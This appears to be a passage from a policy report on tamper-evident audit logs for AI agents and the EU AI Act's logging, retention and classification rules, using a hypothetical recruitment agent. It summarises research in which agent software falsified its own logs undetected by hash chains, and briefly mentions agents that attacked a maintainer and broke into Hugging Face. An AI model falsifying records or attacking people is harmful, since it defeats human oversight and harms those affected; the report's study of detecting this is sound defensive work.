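Engineers have several ways to make a log tamper-evident. *Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks logs from unprotected, through append-only and hash-chained, to signed. An append-only log lets users add entries but not edit them. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and even a small change to the data produces a different hash.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, calculates it roughly as follows:

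hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, eₙ)

Here H is the hash function, n is the entry's number, eₙ is its content and hₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) explains how an auditor checks such a chain. A program starts from a fixed value, recalculates every hash in order and reports the first mismatch. If company A changed the candidate's rank in entry 412 and did nothing else, the check would fail at that entry.

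However, company A controls the whole log, so it could change entry 412 and recalculate every later hash. It could also delete the end of the log. As *BioFirewall* (2026) explains, the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so a shortened log looks the same as one that was always short. The remedy is to give the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals. If a neutral party received the hash of entry 500 on 13 November, company A could not alter entry 412 after that date without creating a mismatch. It could still have altered the entry before then, so the intervals should be short.

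A digital signature shows whose key signed an entry, but it does not stop the holder of the key from signing a new version. Zhang uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single hash represents the whole log. The log's keeper can then prove that an entry belongs to the log without revealing the others. For a log of 10,000 entries, the proof is only 448 bytes. The candidate could use such a proof to check the entry about her without seeing the other applicants' data.

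### Events that nobody recorded

These methods protect an entry only after it has been written. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to a coding agent and making the agent's software falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident logging system, states that completeness is not one of its goals.

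Entries can also disappear by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured a log that silently lost 9.66% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. This could matter when a lead agent's subagents all write to the same log. If entries are numbered, a missing one leaves a gap, but an action that never received a number does not.

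As a remedy, Dai and colleagues tested a second writer, a recorder placed outside the agent's software where it could log every exchange with the model, every program started and every file changed. They then compared this record with the agent's own. Items found only in the outside record pointed to omissions, while items found only in the agent's record pointed to inventions or changes. In a test on 84 runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms. The model developer's stored copies of all 708 model calls also matched the outside record exactly, so a model developer could serve as the second writer for model calls.

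The result is strong, but it comes only from agents working on coding tasks for at most seven minutes. The recorder could also miss a change to the last tool result of a run, because the software never sent that result back to the model. Unless someone else holds a copy of the log, the result also depends on the recorder's operator being honest.

Ordinary business systems can serve the same purpose. In another part of Zhao's constructed case, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the firm's mail server shows four. Only the server reveals the fourth email, and an investigator still cannot tell whether the agent or a person using the same account sent it. Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every type of consequential action. If the employer claimed that a person had approved every rejection, one rejection missing from a complete record of approvals would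 disprove the claim. To confirm it, an auditor would need an independent record of every rejection the agent had sent, perhaps from the employer's mail server.

A second party keeping a log cannot supply the missing reasons for a decision. The reasoning in entry 412 is the model's account, and Ezell and colleagues caution that such accounts do not always match the process that produced the decision. The model developer's copy would confirm that the model wrote those words, but not that the reference determined the ranking.

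### When a complete record is not enough

Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log like company A's may not support the finding a court needs, even if it is complete and unaltered. Janssen considers a log that shows only what happened, when, and whether the system permitted it. From this alone, nobody could establish whether protected data left the organisation, whether a person could have intervened, whether an internal information barrier held, or whether an agent's authority was valid when the agent used it.

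In the barrier example, one agent reads a confidential file about a company deal, and another sends messages to the firm's traders. Both actions are permitted. There is a breach only if information from the file reached the traders, and a list of separate actions does not show whether it did. Janssen concludes that the log must also label events in legally relevant terms, such as marking the file as confidential, and record how they are related, such as noting that the message drew on the file.

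In the recruitment case, too, the log might show that nobody approved the candidate's rejection, but not whether anyone at the employer had the authority and the time to stop it. To show that, it would have to record who could override the agent and how long they had before the email went out.

The argument is sound but close to true by definition, because Janssen's bare log leaves out the facts needed to answer the questions. Entry 412 already contains some of these facts, such as the scope and expiry date of the subagent's permission. Janssen accepts that the point may be trivial if real logs already hold this information, and proposes an experiment in which expert panels would judge the same cases from different kinds of record. The July 2026 paper reports no results from it. Some questions would remain open even with a richer log because, as Zhao notes, a valid approval does not show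 what the person who gave it understood.

### Storage, confidentiality and retention

Storage is probably the smallest burden of keeping a log. In coding tests by Dai and colleagues, the outside record needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the agents' own records, but it took up 2.78 times as much space in practice because two of the agents kept rewriting their files. Chan and colleagues point out that more detailed logs also take more time and expertise to analyse.

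Confidentiality is harder to protect, because the recruitment log would contain CVs, references and the employer's hiring criteria, much of it personal data under EU law. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest logging hashes and keeping the content elsewhere under tighter control, as in entry 412. But a hash in a shared log can still reveal that an interaction took place, and the shared task identifier could help others follow a user between services. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of entries by default and lets the keeper disclose them one at a time. Removing names is less reliable. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data.

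Chan and colleagues would also restrict who sees what. A researcher might receive only statistics, while an investigator would have to show a compelling need before seeing records that identify someone.

How long to keep logs is another trade-off. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some business customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. Zhang notes that the EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months.

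Deleting old entries would normally break a hash chain, but *aiAuthZ* describes a system that erases only an entry's encrypted content and keeps its hash. The chain still passes verification because the system calculated that hash from a fingerprint of the content. An investigator could then confirm that the ranking took place, but could no longer read the reference behind it.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a fixed initial period and extending it if an incident needs investigation. They also suggest longer initial periods for riskier uses, such as financial decisions. Hiring seems to need a longer initial period too, because an extension helps only if someone complains before the logs are deleted, and a candidate may not learn for months that an agent was involved.

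## What does the EU AI Act require to be logged and kept?

The EU AI Act turns some of these recommendations into legal duties. The provider of a high-risk AI system must build in automatic logging, and both the provider and the deployer must keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet. A July 2026 regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed the duties for recruitment systems from August 2026 to December 2027. It did not change the wording of the logging articles. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains both the articles and the amendments.

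The recruitment case shows how the duties would work once they apply. Suppose for now that company A's agent is a single high-risk system that starts no subagents and does not call company B. Company A is its provider and the employer is its deployer.

### What the system must be able to record

Under Article 12 of the Act, a high-risk system must be designed to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a page in its online guide to the Act. Notes typed up by a recruiter would not be enough, so Company A has to build the logging function into the agent before selling it.

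The log does not have to cover everything the agent does. It must make the system's operation traceable to a degree that suits its purpose, and it must capture events relevant to three tasks:

- **Spotting risks and major changes.** The log should help someone notice when the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or when a "substantial modification" may have occurred. This is a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. An update that let the agent send rejections without a human check might count.
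- **Post-market monitoring.** Company A must keep track of how its system performs after sale.
- **Monitoring by the deployer.** The employer must watch how the agent works in use.

Company A has to work out for itself which fields these purposes require. To reveal discrimination, the log would need at least the rankings and some information about the people ranked. To reveal a substantial modification, it would need version numbers. But company A could plausibly argue that a log with far less detail than entry 412 complies, for example one without the model's stated reasoning.

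The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face caught on camera. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Normally at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for some police and border uses. The Act has no similar list for hiring, where one would help a rejected candidate by showing whether anyone had checked the rejection.

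*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that Article 12 already requires more than most companies record. Current logs tend to cover inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors. According to the paper, that is not enough where people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a lack of real human oversight. The argument is convincing as a description of what an investigator needs, but less convincing as a reading of the law. Lawmakers required the names of human checkers only for biometric systems, which suggests that they did not mean to require them everywhere. But one purpose of the logs is to support the deployer's monitoring, which is broad enough that an authority could ask for more than technical events.

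Providers of recruitment systems carry out their own conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. No outside body therefore has to check company A's logging before the agent goes on sale.

### Instructions for reading the log

Article 13 requires company A to supply instructions for use. Where relevant, these must describe the mechanisms that allow the employer to collect, store and interpret the logs. The instructions might explain how to export the record for one vacancy, or what it means when an entry marks a CV as "partly read".

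The article requires a description of whatever mechanisms the system has, but it does not expressly require company A to give the employer a copy of every log. Company A could keep the full record on its own servers and offer the employer a summary screen, as long as the employer could still monitor the agent properly.

### What the deployer must do with it

Under Article 26(5), the employer must monitor the agent according to company A's instructions. If the employer has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the agent and inform both the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) and either company A or the distributor.

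After a serious incident, the employer must immediately tell company A, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a log showing that the agent ranked women lower because of their sex would probably reveal one, but a log showing a single misread CV probably would not.

The article sets no schedule for reviewing logs. An employer could store all the logs and review them only after a complaint, but it would then struggle to show that it had monitored the agent.

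### Who keeps which log

Articles 16 and 19 require the provider of a high-risk system to keep the logs that the system generates automatically, and Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer. Each party must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The summary at the top of the European Commission's *Article 26* leaves out this limit and describes the duty as keeping logs for at least six months.

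The Act does not define control. In simple cases the answer depends on where the agent runs and who can obtain its records.

| How the recruitment agent runs | What company A probably has to keep | What the employer probably has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| On company A's servers, and the employer sees only the results | The full log | Little or nothing |
| On company A's servers, and the employer downloads a copy of the log | The full log | Its copy |
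| On the employer's servers, and company A has no access | Nothing | The full log |
| On the employer's servers, which send error reports to company A | The error reports | The full log |

If both companies control a copy of the log, both must keep it. It is less clear who must keep the log when the employer can read it on a website but only company A can delete it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, among other articles, and these could settle the question. Until then, company A and the employer would be wise to agree in their contract who stores what.

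Under this wording, Company A can largely decide who controls the log because it designs the agent. If it keeps everything on its own servers, a company that may later be under investigation will hold the only complete record.

These duties do not cover some other useful records. The company behind the interview calendar may record each booking request it receives, but the recruitment agent did not generate that record. The developer of the underlying model may store the agent's model calls, but Articles 19 and 26 do not require it to unless it is also the agent's provider or deployer.

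### How long they must keep it

Both companies must keep their logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. The Act does not state when the period starts, but the natural reading is that it runs from when each entry is created.

Suppose the duties apply and the employer rejects the candidate on 10 January 2028. If six months were long enough for a recruitment system, company A could delete the log entry about her in July. The employer must tell her that it is using a high-risk AI system on her, but she may still need time to suspect a mistake, find out where to complain and persuade someone to ask for the log. A sensible retention period for hiring would cover the time that national law allows for bringing a discrimination claim.

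The logs are separate from the technical documentation, which company A must keep for 10 years after putting the system on the market. Several years after the rejection, an authority could still read how company A designed the agent to rank people, but if the logs had been deleted, it might not be able to find out how the agent ranked this candidate.

The six-month minimum applies unless EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Another law might require company A to keep the log for longer or to delete parts of it sooner. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids companies to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, so company A can't treat Article 19 as permission to store every CV indefinitely. The Act contains no guidance on how to reconcile the two laws in a particular case. Storing the CVs separately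 from the event records, as in entry 412, would at least let company A keep each for a different period.

Financial institutions that are subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. As deployers, they meet the Act's general monitoring duty by complying with those governance rules. These provisions seem to cover any high-risk system the institutions use, so a bank that bought company A's agent would keep the agent's hiring logs with its financial services records, even though the financial supervisor enforces the Act only for systems directly connected with financial services.

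The amended Act also lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, order companies under its supervision to keep all the data the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. It supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If company A had trained its agent's model itself, the AI Office could therefore order it to keep the candidate's records beyond six months. If company A had bought access to another company's model, a national authority would normally be responsible for supervising the agent.

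### Who may see it

Article 21 requires providers to give a competent authority access to the logs they control when it makes a reasoned request. The authority must treat the logs as confidential. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, and the authority can ask that representative for the logs instead.

Article 21 covers only providers, but the employer has a more general duty under Article 26(12) to cooperate with the authorities, which presumably includes handing over logs when an authority needs them. This duty matters when the agent runs on the employer's servers and company A has nothing to disclose.

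Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, can also obtain information through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body investigating whether the agent disadvantages older applicants could probably obtain the logs this way, without first working out who holds them.

Article 21 does not give the candidate access to the log. She can complain to the market surveillance authority, which might then request the log. Data protection law separately allows her to request the personal data that a company holds about her, but this is not a right to inspect the agent's full activity log.

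### What the Act leaves out

The Act does not prescribe a log format, so two companies could use completely different structures as long as both serve the purposes in Article 12. An authority comparing ten recruitment systems might have to learn ten formats before it could look for bias that shows up only across many employers.

The Act does not expressly require tamper-evident logs either. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. This gives company A a reason to secure its servers but does not stop it from rewriting its own records. A company that gives an authority a falsified log could be fined for supplying incorrect information, but only if the authority notices the falsification. The tests by Dai and colleagues suggest that authorities often would not notice.

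No article of the Act requires an agent identifier. A log entry does not have to show which running copy of an agent acted, and the agent does not have to present a label to the services it uses. Article 12 arguably requires instance numbers indirectly, because a system running as thousands of copies is traceable only if its log distinguishes them. Even then, the numbers could stay in company A's files, where no counterparty would see them. The Digital Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes for the kinds of system an outside assessment body is qualified to assess.

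### Registration and disclosure are not agent identifiers

Several other duties in the Act reveal information about an AI system or its provider, but none of them links an action to the agent instance that performed it, so they do not amount to a requirement for agent identifiers.

| Measure | Who learns something | What they learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's name and address on the system or its documents | Mainly the employer | Company A provides the system | Which copy acted |
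| Entry in the EU database | Anyone who searches it | Company A provides this recruitment system | Which employer used it, and which copy acted |
| Notice to people affected by decisions | The candidate | The employer uses a high-risk AI system on her | Which copy acted, and possibly who provides it |
| Notice that a person is interacting with AI | The person in the conversation | They are dealing with an AI system | Whose system it is |
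| Agent identifier, as researchers propose it | A counterparty or a registry | Which agent acted and, if someone has checked, who is accountable | Who is at fault |

Under Article 49, company A must register itself and its system in a public EU database before putting the system on the market. The product has one entry, however many employers use it or copies run. Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system, but private employers do not have to. If the candidate knew the product's name, she could look up company A, but she could not use a label from her rejection email to find the agent that sent it. Entries for certain police, migration and border systems are in a restricted section that the public cannot search.

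Under Article 50, if an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If the recruitment agent exchanged messages with the candidate about an interview, she would have to learn by the first message that it was an AI system. The duty protects people, so the agent would not have to tell a booking website or another company's agent that it is AI. Article 50 also requires machine-readable marking of AI-generated text, images, audio and video, with some exceptions. Such a mark can show that an AI system produced a text without identifying the system.

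These disclosure duties already apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that most of Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026 and that older systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

### When the logging duties start

The logging duties start later. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device. The European Union says it delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their national authorities.

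Company A probably doesn't have to register its agent as a high-risk system before December 2027. The Digital Omnibus did not formally postpone registration, but this kind of registration depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and those rules start on the new dates.

An exemption for older systems could delay the effect on agents much longer. If company A puts its agent on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only after a significant change to the agent's design. The cutoff applies to the date the first unit of that type and model went on sale, so an employer who buys an unchanged version in 2029 could lawfully receive an agent without the logging that Article 12 describes. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

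The effect of this exemption will depend on what counts as a significant change. Agent providers often replace the underlying model, add tools and rewrite instructions. Switching to a model that ranks candidates differently looks like a significant design change, while correcting a spelling mistake does not. The Act leaves it unclear how to classify many changes between these extremes, and providers will have an incentive to describe their updates as minor.

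### Unfinished logging standards

Technical standards could supply much of the detail that Article 12 lacks. If the EU publishes a reference to a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Without such a standard, the company has to show by other means that its log meets Article 12.

Two standards on logging are in preparation. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, is CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which the European standards bodies sent to their members for comment in May 2026. According to the German standards institute's project description (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*), it contains requirements and guidance on logging, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It covers all sectors, so recruitment companies may still have to work out which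 events matter in hiring.

The international draft is ISO/IEC 24970. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, it specifies common capabilities and requirements for event logging and an information model, which sets out what kinds of data a log holds and how they relate. This could give different companies' logs a shared structure. The draft is also meant to be used alongside a company's risk management, so that the risks the company has identified can guide what it records.

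*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in early June 2026 that the international standard had just reached its final-draft stage and the European one was open for comment. The catalogue entry gave 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970. If that date holds, companies will have less than six months to adapt to the published version before the duties for recruitment systems begin. Company A would be unwise to wait, because adding a log to a finished agent is likely to be harder than designing one in, and the drafts already give a general idea of what the final standards will contain.

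### Fines for failing to log or keep records

Article 99 sets the maximum fines, and member states lay down the detailed rules. A provider that breaches Article 16 or a deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 16 requires providers to build systems that comply with Article 12 and to keep the logs. The Act's higher maximum of €35 million or 7% applies to prohibited AI practices, not to logging failures.

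For smaller companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. If company A were a small business with a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine would be €600,000. The Digital Omnibus extended this treatment to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the official definition of a small or medium-sized business. Many companies that sell agents may fall into one of these groups, in which case their maximum fine is much lower than the headline figure.

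Supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority's request carries a lower maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. This would apply if company A removed the candidate's entry from a log before handing it over.

The penalty for refusing outright to hand over the log is less clear. Article 21 gives authorities access to the log, but it is not on the list of breaches that carry the €15 million maximum in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text. A national authority might treat the refusal as a failure to demonstrate conformity, which Article 16 covers, or rely on any penalty its own country has created. The AI Office has a clearer power over the systems it supervises. It can fine a company for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, and can add daily penalties until the company complies with a formal demand for information.

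## Which AI agents do the EU duties reach, and who must carry them out?

The logging duties apply to company A's recruitment agent because of its purpose. The EU AI Act has no category for agents, but according to a European Commission Q&A page, the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model already cover them. An agent usually counts as an AI system because it combines a model with some form of interface. It must then follow the same rules as any other AI system with the same purpose.

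The logging duties therefore do not depend on what an agent can do. They cover a simple program that scores CVs but may not cover an agent that can spend money, send emails and start subagents.

### Which agents fall inside the duties

Apart from AI in regulated products, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose matches one of the uses in Annex III. These uses fall into eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Only the listed uses count, so a system is not high-risk merely because a personnel department uses it.

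| Agent | Normally high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants for an employer | Yes | Recruitment is on the list |
| Scores individuals who apply for loans | Yes | Assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the list |
| Scores companies from their accounts | No | The credit entry covers only natural persons |
| Offers delivery slots to couriers according to how quickly they respond | Yes | Allocating work by individual behaviour is on the list |
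| Ranks vacancies for a job seeker | No | The job seeker controls it, outside the employer's selection process |
| Writes and tests software | No | Not on the list |
| Compares prices and buys goods | No | Not on the list |
| Handles email, calendars and documents | Depends on the provider | The provider may or may not have excluded high-risk uses |

While preparing its proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. That estimate predates today's agents, but a large share of them probably also falls outside the logging duties, because coding, shopping and office work are among their most common uses.

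Neither the agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer nor the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face appear to have had a purpose on the list, so the Act's logging articles would not have required anyone to record what they did or to keep the records for six months. The companies involved may well have kept logs for billing, security or debugging, but they could decide what to record and when to delete it.

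Other parts of the Act still apply to such agents, including the disclosure rules in Article 50. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also manage serious risks. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission can learn a good deal about a model developer from such enquiries, but they do not give an injured person a log of what one agent did.

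### How the provider's own materials decide the classification

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, is the most detailed guidance on these boundaries. The consultation closed on 23 July, and Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. In September, the Commission's help desk for the Act still described the guidelines as a draft. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities are likely to use it as a starting point.

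Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, as shown by the instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. The provider must assess this purpose before selling the system, even if no one ever uses it for the high-risk purpose. Human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so Company A could not take its recruitment agent out of the high-risk category by requiring a recruiter to approve every ranking.

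This test is hard to apply to general-purpose agents, which can do many jobs that their providers never mention. Under the draft, if a provider presents an agent as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, authorities should treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The agent would then be high-risk even if most customers used it only for low-risk tasks such as managing their calendars.

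Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not necessarily keep an agent out of the high-risk category. If the terms prohibit hiring decisions but the provider's website shows the agent picking the five best applicants, the agent is still high-risk. The exclusion has to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

This rule stops providers from advertising a use while disclaiming responsibility for it. It probably won't subject many general office agents to the logging duties, because a careful provider can easily exclude hiring and credit decisions throughout its materials. The draft also leaves open what happens if a provider's materials consistently exclude these uses but its own usage data show that thousands of customers are screening CVs anyway.

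### The exemption for minor tasks

Some systems with a purpose on the list escape the duties because they have little influence on the decision. Article 6(3) exempts a system that does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
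- prepares for an assessment without making it

In the European Commission's hiring examples, an agent that only schedules interviews can be exempt, as can one that sorts CV information into a database for recruiters to search. A system that scores applicants' answers cannot be exempt, because its scores influence who gets an interview. Any system that profiles people is also ineligible. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things such as people's reliability or performance at work, which most agents that judge candidates will do.

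The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It must write down its reasons before selling the system and register the system in the EU database. If the exemption applies, neither the provider nor the deployer has the logging duties. A market surveillance authority can overrule the provider and penalise it for misclassifying the system to avoid the rules, but the authority must first find the system and question its classification.

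### Agents made of several parts

The draft treats linked AI systems as one system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Otherwise, a provider could split a recruitment agent into small components and claim the exemption for each. The draft expressly extends this rule to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

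In the recruitment case, company A's CV-reading subagent might qualify for the exemption if it worked alone. But the ranking subagent relies on its summaries, and a summary that leaves out a candidate's best qualification could keep her from getting the job. The two subagents would therefore count as parts of one high-risk system, which also affects what its log must cover.

The draft makes an exception for procedural or preparatory functions that are "genuinely separable" and do not feed into the examination of an individual case. The booking subagent might qualify if it received only the names of candidates the employer had already chosen to interview. It would not qualify if it also reported how quickly each candidate replied and the ranking used this information.

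Another paragraph of the draft is harder to reconcile with this exception. Read literally, it denies the exception to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", whatever the system does. The booking subagent would then be high-risk simply because it works with other agents. The law firm Freshfields reads the guidelines as still allowing a limited exception for separable components. That seems the better interpretation, since the literal one would make the exception almost useless for agents. A small change of wording in the final version could resolve the conflict.

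### How a company becomes a provider

Article 25(1) can turn a company into the provider of a system that it did not develop. This happens in three situations.

A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. If a staffing agency sold company A's recruitment agent under the agency's brand, the agency would take on the provider's duties, though its contract with company A could allocate the work differently.

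A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk. An employer might do this by rewriting company A's agent to reject candidates without a human check.

Lastly, a company becomes the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The draft expressly mentions general-purpose systems in this provision. This route matters most for agents because a new instruction may be enough to change an agent's purpose.

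### An office agent that screens job applications

Suppose an employer uses the general office agent it already pays company D for instead of buying company A's recruitment agent. A manager tells the office agent to read 200 applications, rank them and draft the rejections. Who has to provide the log depends largely on how company D has presented its product.

| How company D presents the agent | Likely provider | Employer's role |
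|---|---|---|
| It advertises hiring as one of the uses | Company D | Deployer |
| It describes the agent as suitable for any office task and excludes nothing | Company D | Deployer |
| Its terms exclude hiring, but its demonstration video shows the agent ranking CVs | Company D | Deployer |
| All its materials clearly exclude hiring | The employer, if it has changed the agent's intended purpose | Provider and deployer |

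In the first three situations, company D should have built the logging into its agent, and the employer has only a deployer's duties.

The last situation is difficult because the Act defines an agent's intended purpose by what the provider intends, so it is not obvious that the employer has changed it. If the employer saved a set of screening instructions, connected the agent to its applicant database and told all its recruiters to use it, it would be hard to deny that the employer had given the agent a new purpose. If one manager pasted in some CVs on a single occasion, the employer could argue that this was merely misuse of company D's product, although the candidates would face much the same risk.

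If the employer is the provider, it must meet the requirements for high-risk systems, including automatic logging and registration, but it may be unable to because company D controls the software. Article 25(2) normally requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one and supply the necessary information and technical access. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly stated that its system must not become high-risk. By excluding hiring, company D can therefore avoid both the provider's duties and the duty to help the employer meet them.

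The lawful course for the employer would often be to stop using the agent for job applications. That is a reasonable result if employers know the rule and follow it. Otherwise, a rejected candidate may find that the product is not in the high-risk section of the EU database, that the employer kept no log, and that company D deleted its records after a month. An authority would have grounds under the Act to fine the employer, but the evidence would still be missing.

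### The planned guidelines on Article 25

The Commission said in its May draft that it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 to explain in more detail when each of the three situations applies, but it gave no date for them. The EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also lists separate guidance on substantial modification. Employers do not yet have an official answer on whether a saved prompt can make them providers.

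These guidelines could help most by giving examples of changes to an agent's instructions, memory and tools. A company can greatly alter an agent without changing its model or code, for instance by giving it access to a new database, and it is unclear which of these changes count as substantial.

### Agents whose behaviour drifts

Even a company that knows it is the provider may have trouble complying. Nannini and colleagues argued in April 2026 that high-risk agents cannot currently comply with the Act if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Behavioural drift is a gradual change in how a system acts that nobody decided to make.

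Suppose company A's agent remembers recruiters' corrections and uses them in later rankings. After a year it might rank people with career breaks lower, though neither company A nor the employer told it to. Company A's conformity assessment covered the agent as it was when it went on sale. The European Commission says providers of high-risk systems should anticipate how their systems will develop and address this in their risk management. It also says a substantial modification may require a new assessment. If company A doesn't know when or why the rankings changed, it cannot judge whether the agent needs a new assessment.

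The Act leaves some room for systems that learn after sale. Under Article 43, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned for them in its original assessment and documented them. Company A could set limits on what the agent may learn, log every change to its memory and run the same test applications through it each month. The argument therefore applies most clearly to agents whose providers have no such controls, and barring their use in hiring seems to be an intended effect of the Act rather than a flaw.

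But these controls may not be enough. A fixed set of test applications could miss a change that affects only unusual candidates. The underlying model's developer might also update it without telling company A, and then even a perfect record of the agent's memory would not show the cause of the drift. If the drift came from the employer's own corrections, company A and the employer might each argue that the other had modified the system.

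### People who use agents privately

People who use an agent privately, for example to plan a holiday, do the shopping or apply for jobs, are not deployers, so they do not have to monitor it or keep its logs. A self-employed plumber who uses an agent to choose an apprentice is a deployer, because that use is professional.

A company that provides a system keeps its duties even when people use the system privately. The European Commission treats a tool that ranks self-employed tradespeople for consumers on an online platform as high-risk, because the ranking affects who gets work. The tool's provider has logging duties, even though a householder who uses it to find a plumber has none.

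The EU duties offer less protection when a private person runs the agent independently. If the agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer was a hobby project, its operator was not a deployer.

### Should autonomy make an agent high-risk?

Some researchers think the Act bases high-risk status on the wrong feature. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, and Yousefi and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent's autonomy should count towards that status. Nugteren (2026) would weigh how proactive an agent is and which tools it can use. A shopping agent that acts on its own initiative and can make payments might then be high-risk, although shopping is not on the Act's high-risk list.

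The opposing view is that regulating by purpose, as lawmakers chose to do, is sufficient. A hiring mistake can damage someone's career whether an agent or a simple scoring program made it, while a highly autonomous agent that renames holiday photographs can do little harm. The European Commission describes the list of uses as a way to keep the rules targeted and spare most AI systems unnecessary burdens.

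A provider can also usually determine a system's purpose before selling it. Autonomy depends partly on the customer, because the same coding agent can ask for approval before every command or work unattended all night. A legal threshold based on autonomy would have to specify which setting counted. The purpose of a general-purpose agent also depends partly on the customer, as company D's office agent shows. Tool access may be easier to check than either purpose or autonomy, since a provider knows whether its agent can make payments or send emails.

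The Act already takes autonomy into account elsewhere. Whether the Commission designates a model as having systemic risk, which brings additional duties for its developer, can depend partly on the model's level of autonomy and use of tools. The Commission must also consider autonomy, among other factors, before adding a use to Annex III. But it can add uses only within the eight existing areas, so it could not use this power to cover shopping agents in general.

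The critics have a strong point about tracing. An agent is hard to trace because it acts through many outside services without anyone watching, whether it is used for shopping or recruitment. But high-risk status brings many duties besides logging, including a conformity assessment, risk management and human oversight, and imposing them all on every autonomous coding agent would be a costly way to get better records. A separate logging duty for agents that can make payments or change outside systems would address tracing more directly, though it would need new legislation.

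The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. Uuk reports that members of the AI Act Advisory Forum, which includes civil society and industry, met on 16 November 2026 and discussed agents as a possible subject for their future advice.

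## What have governments and courts outside the EU asked for?

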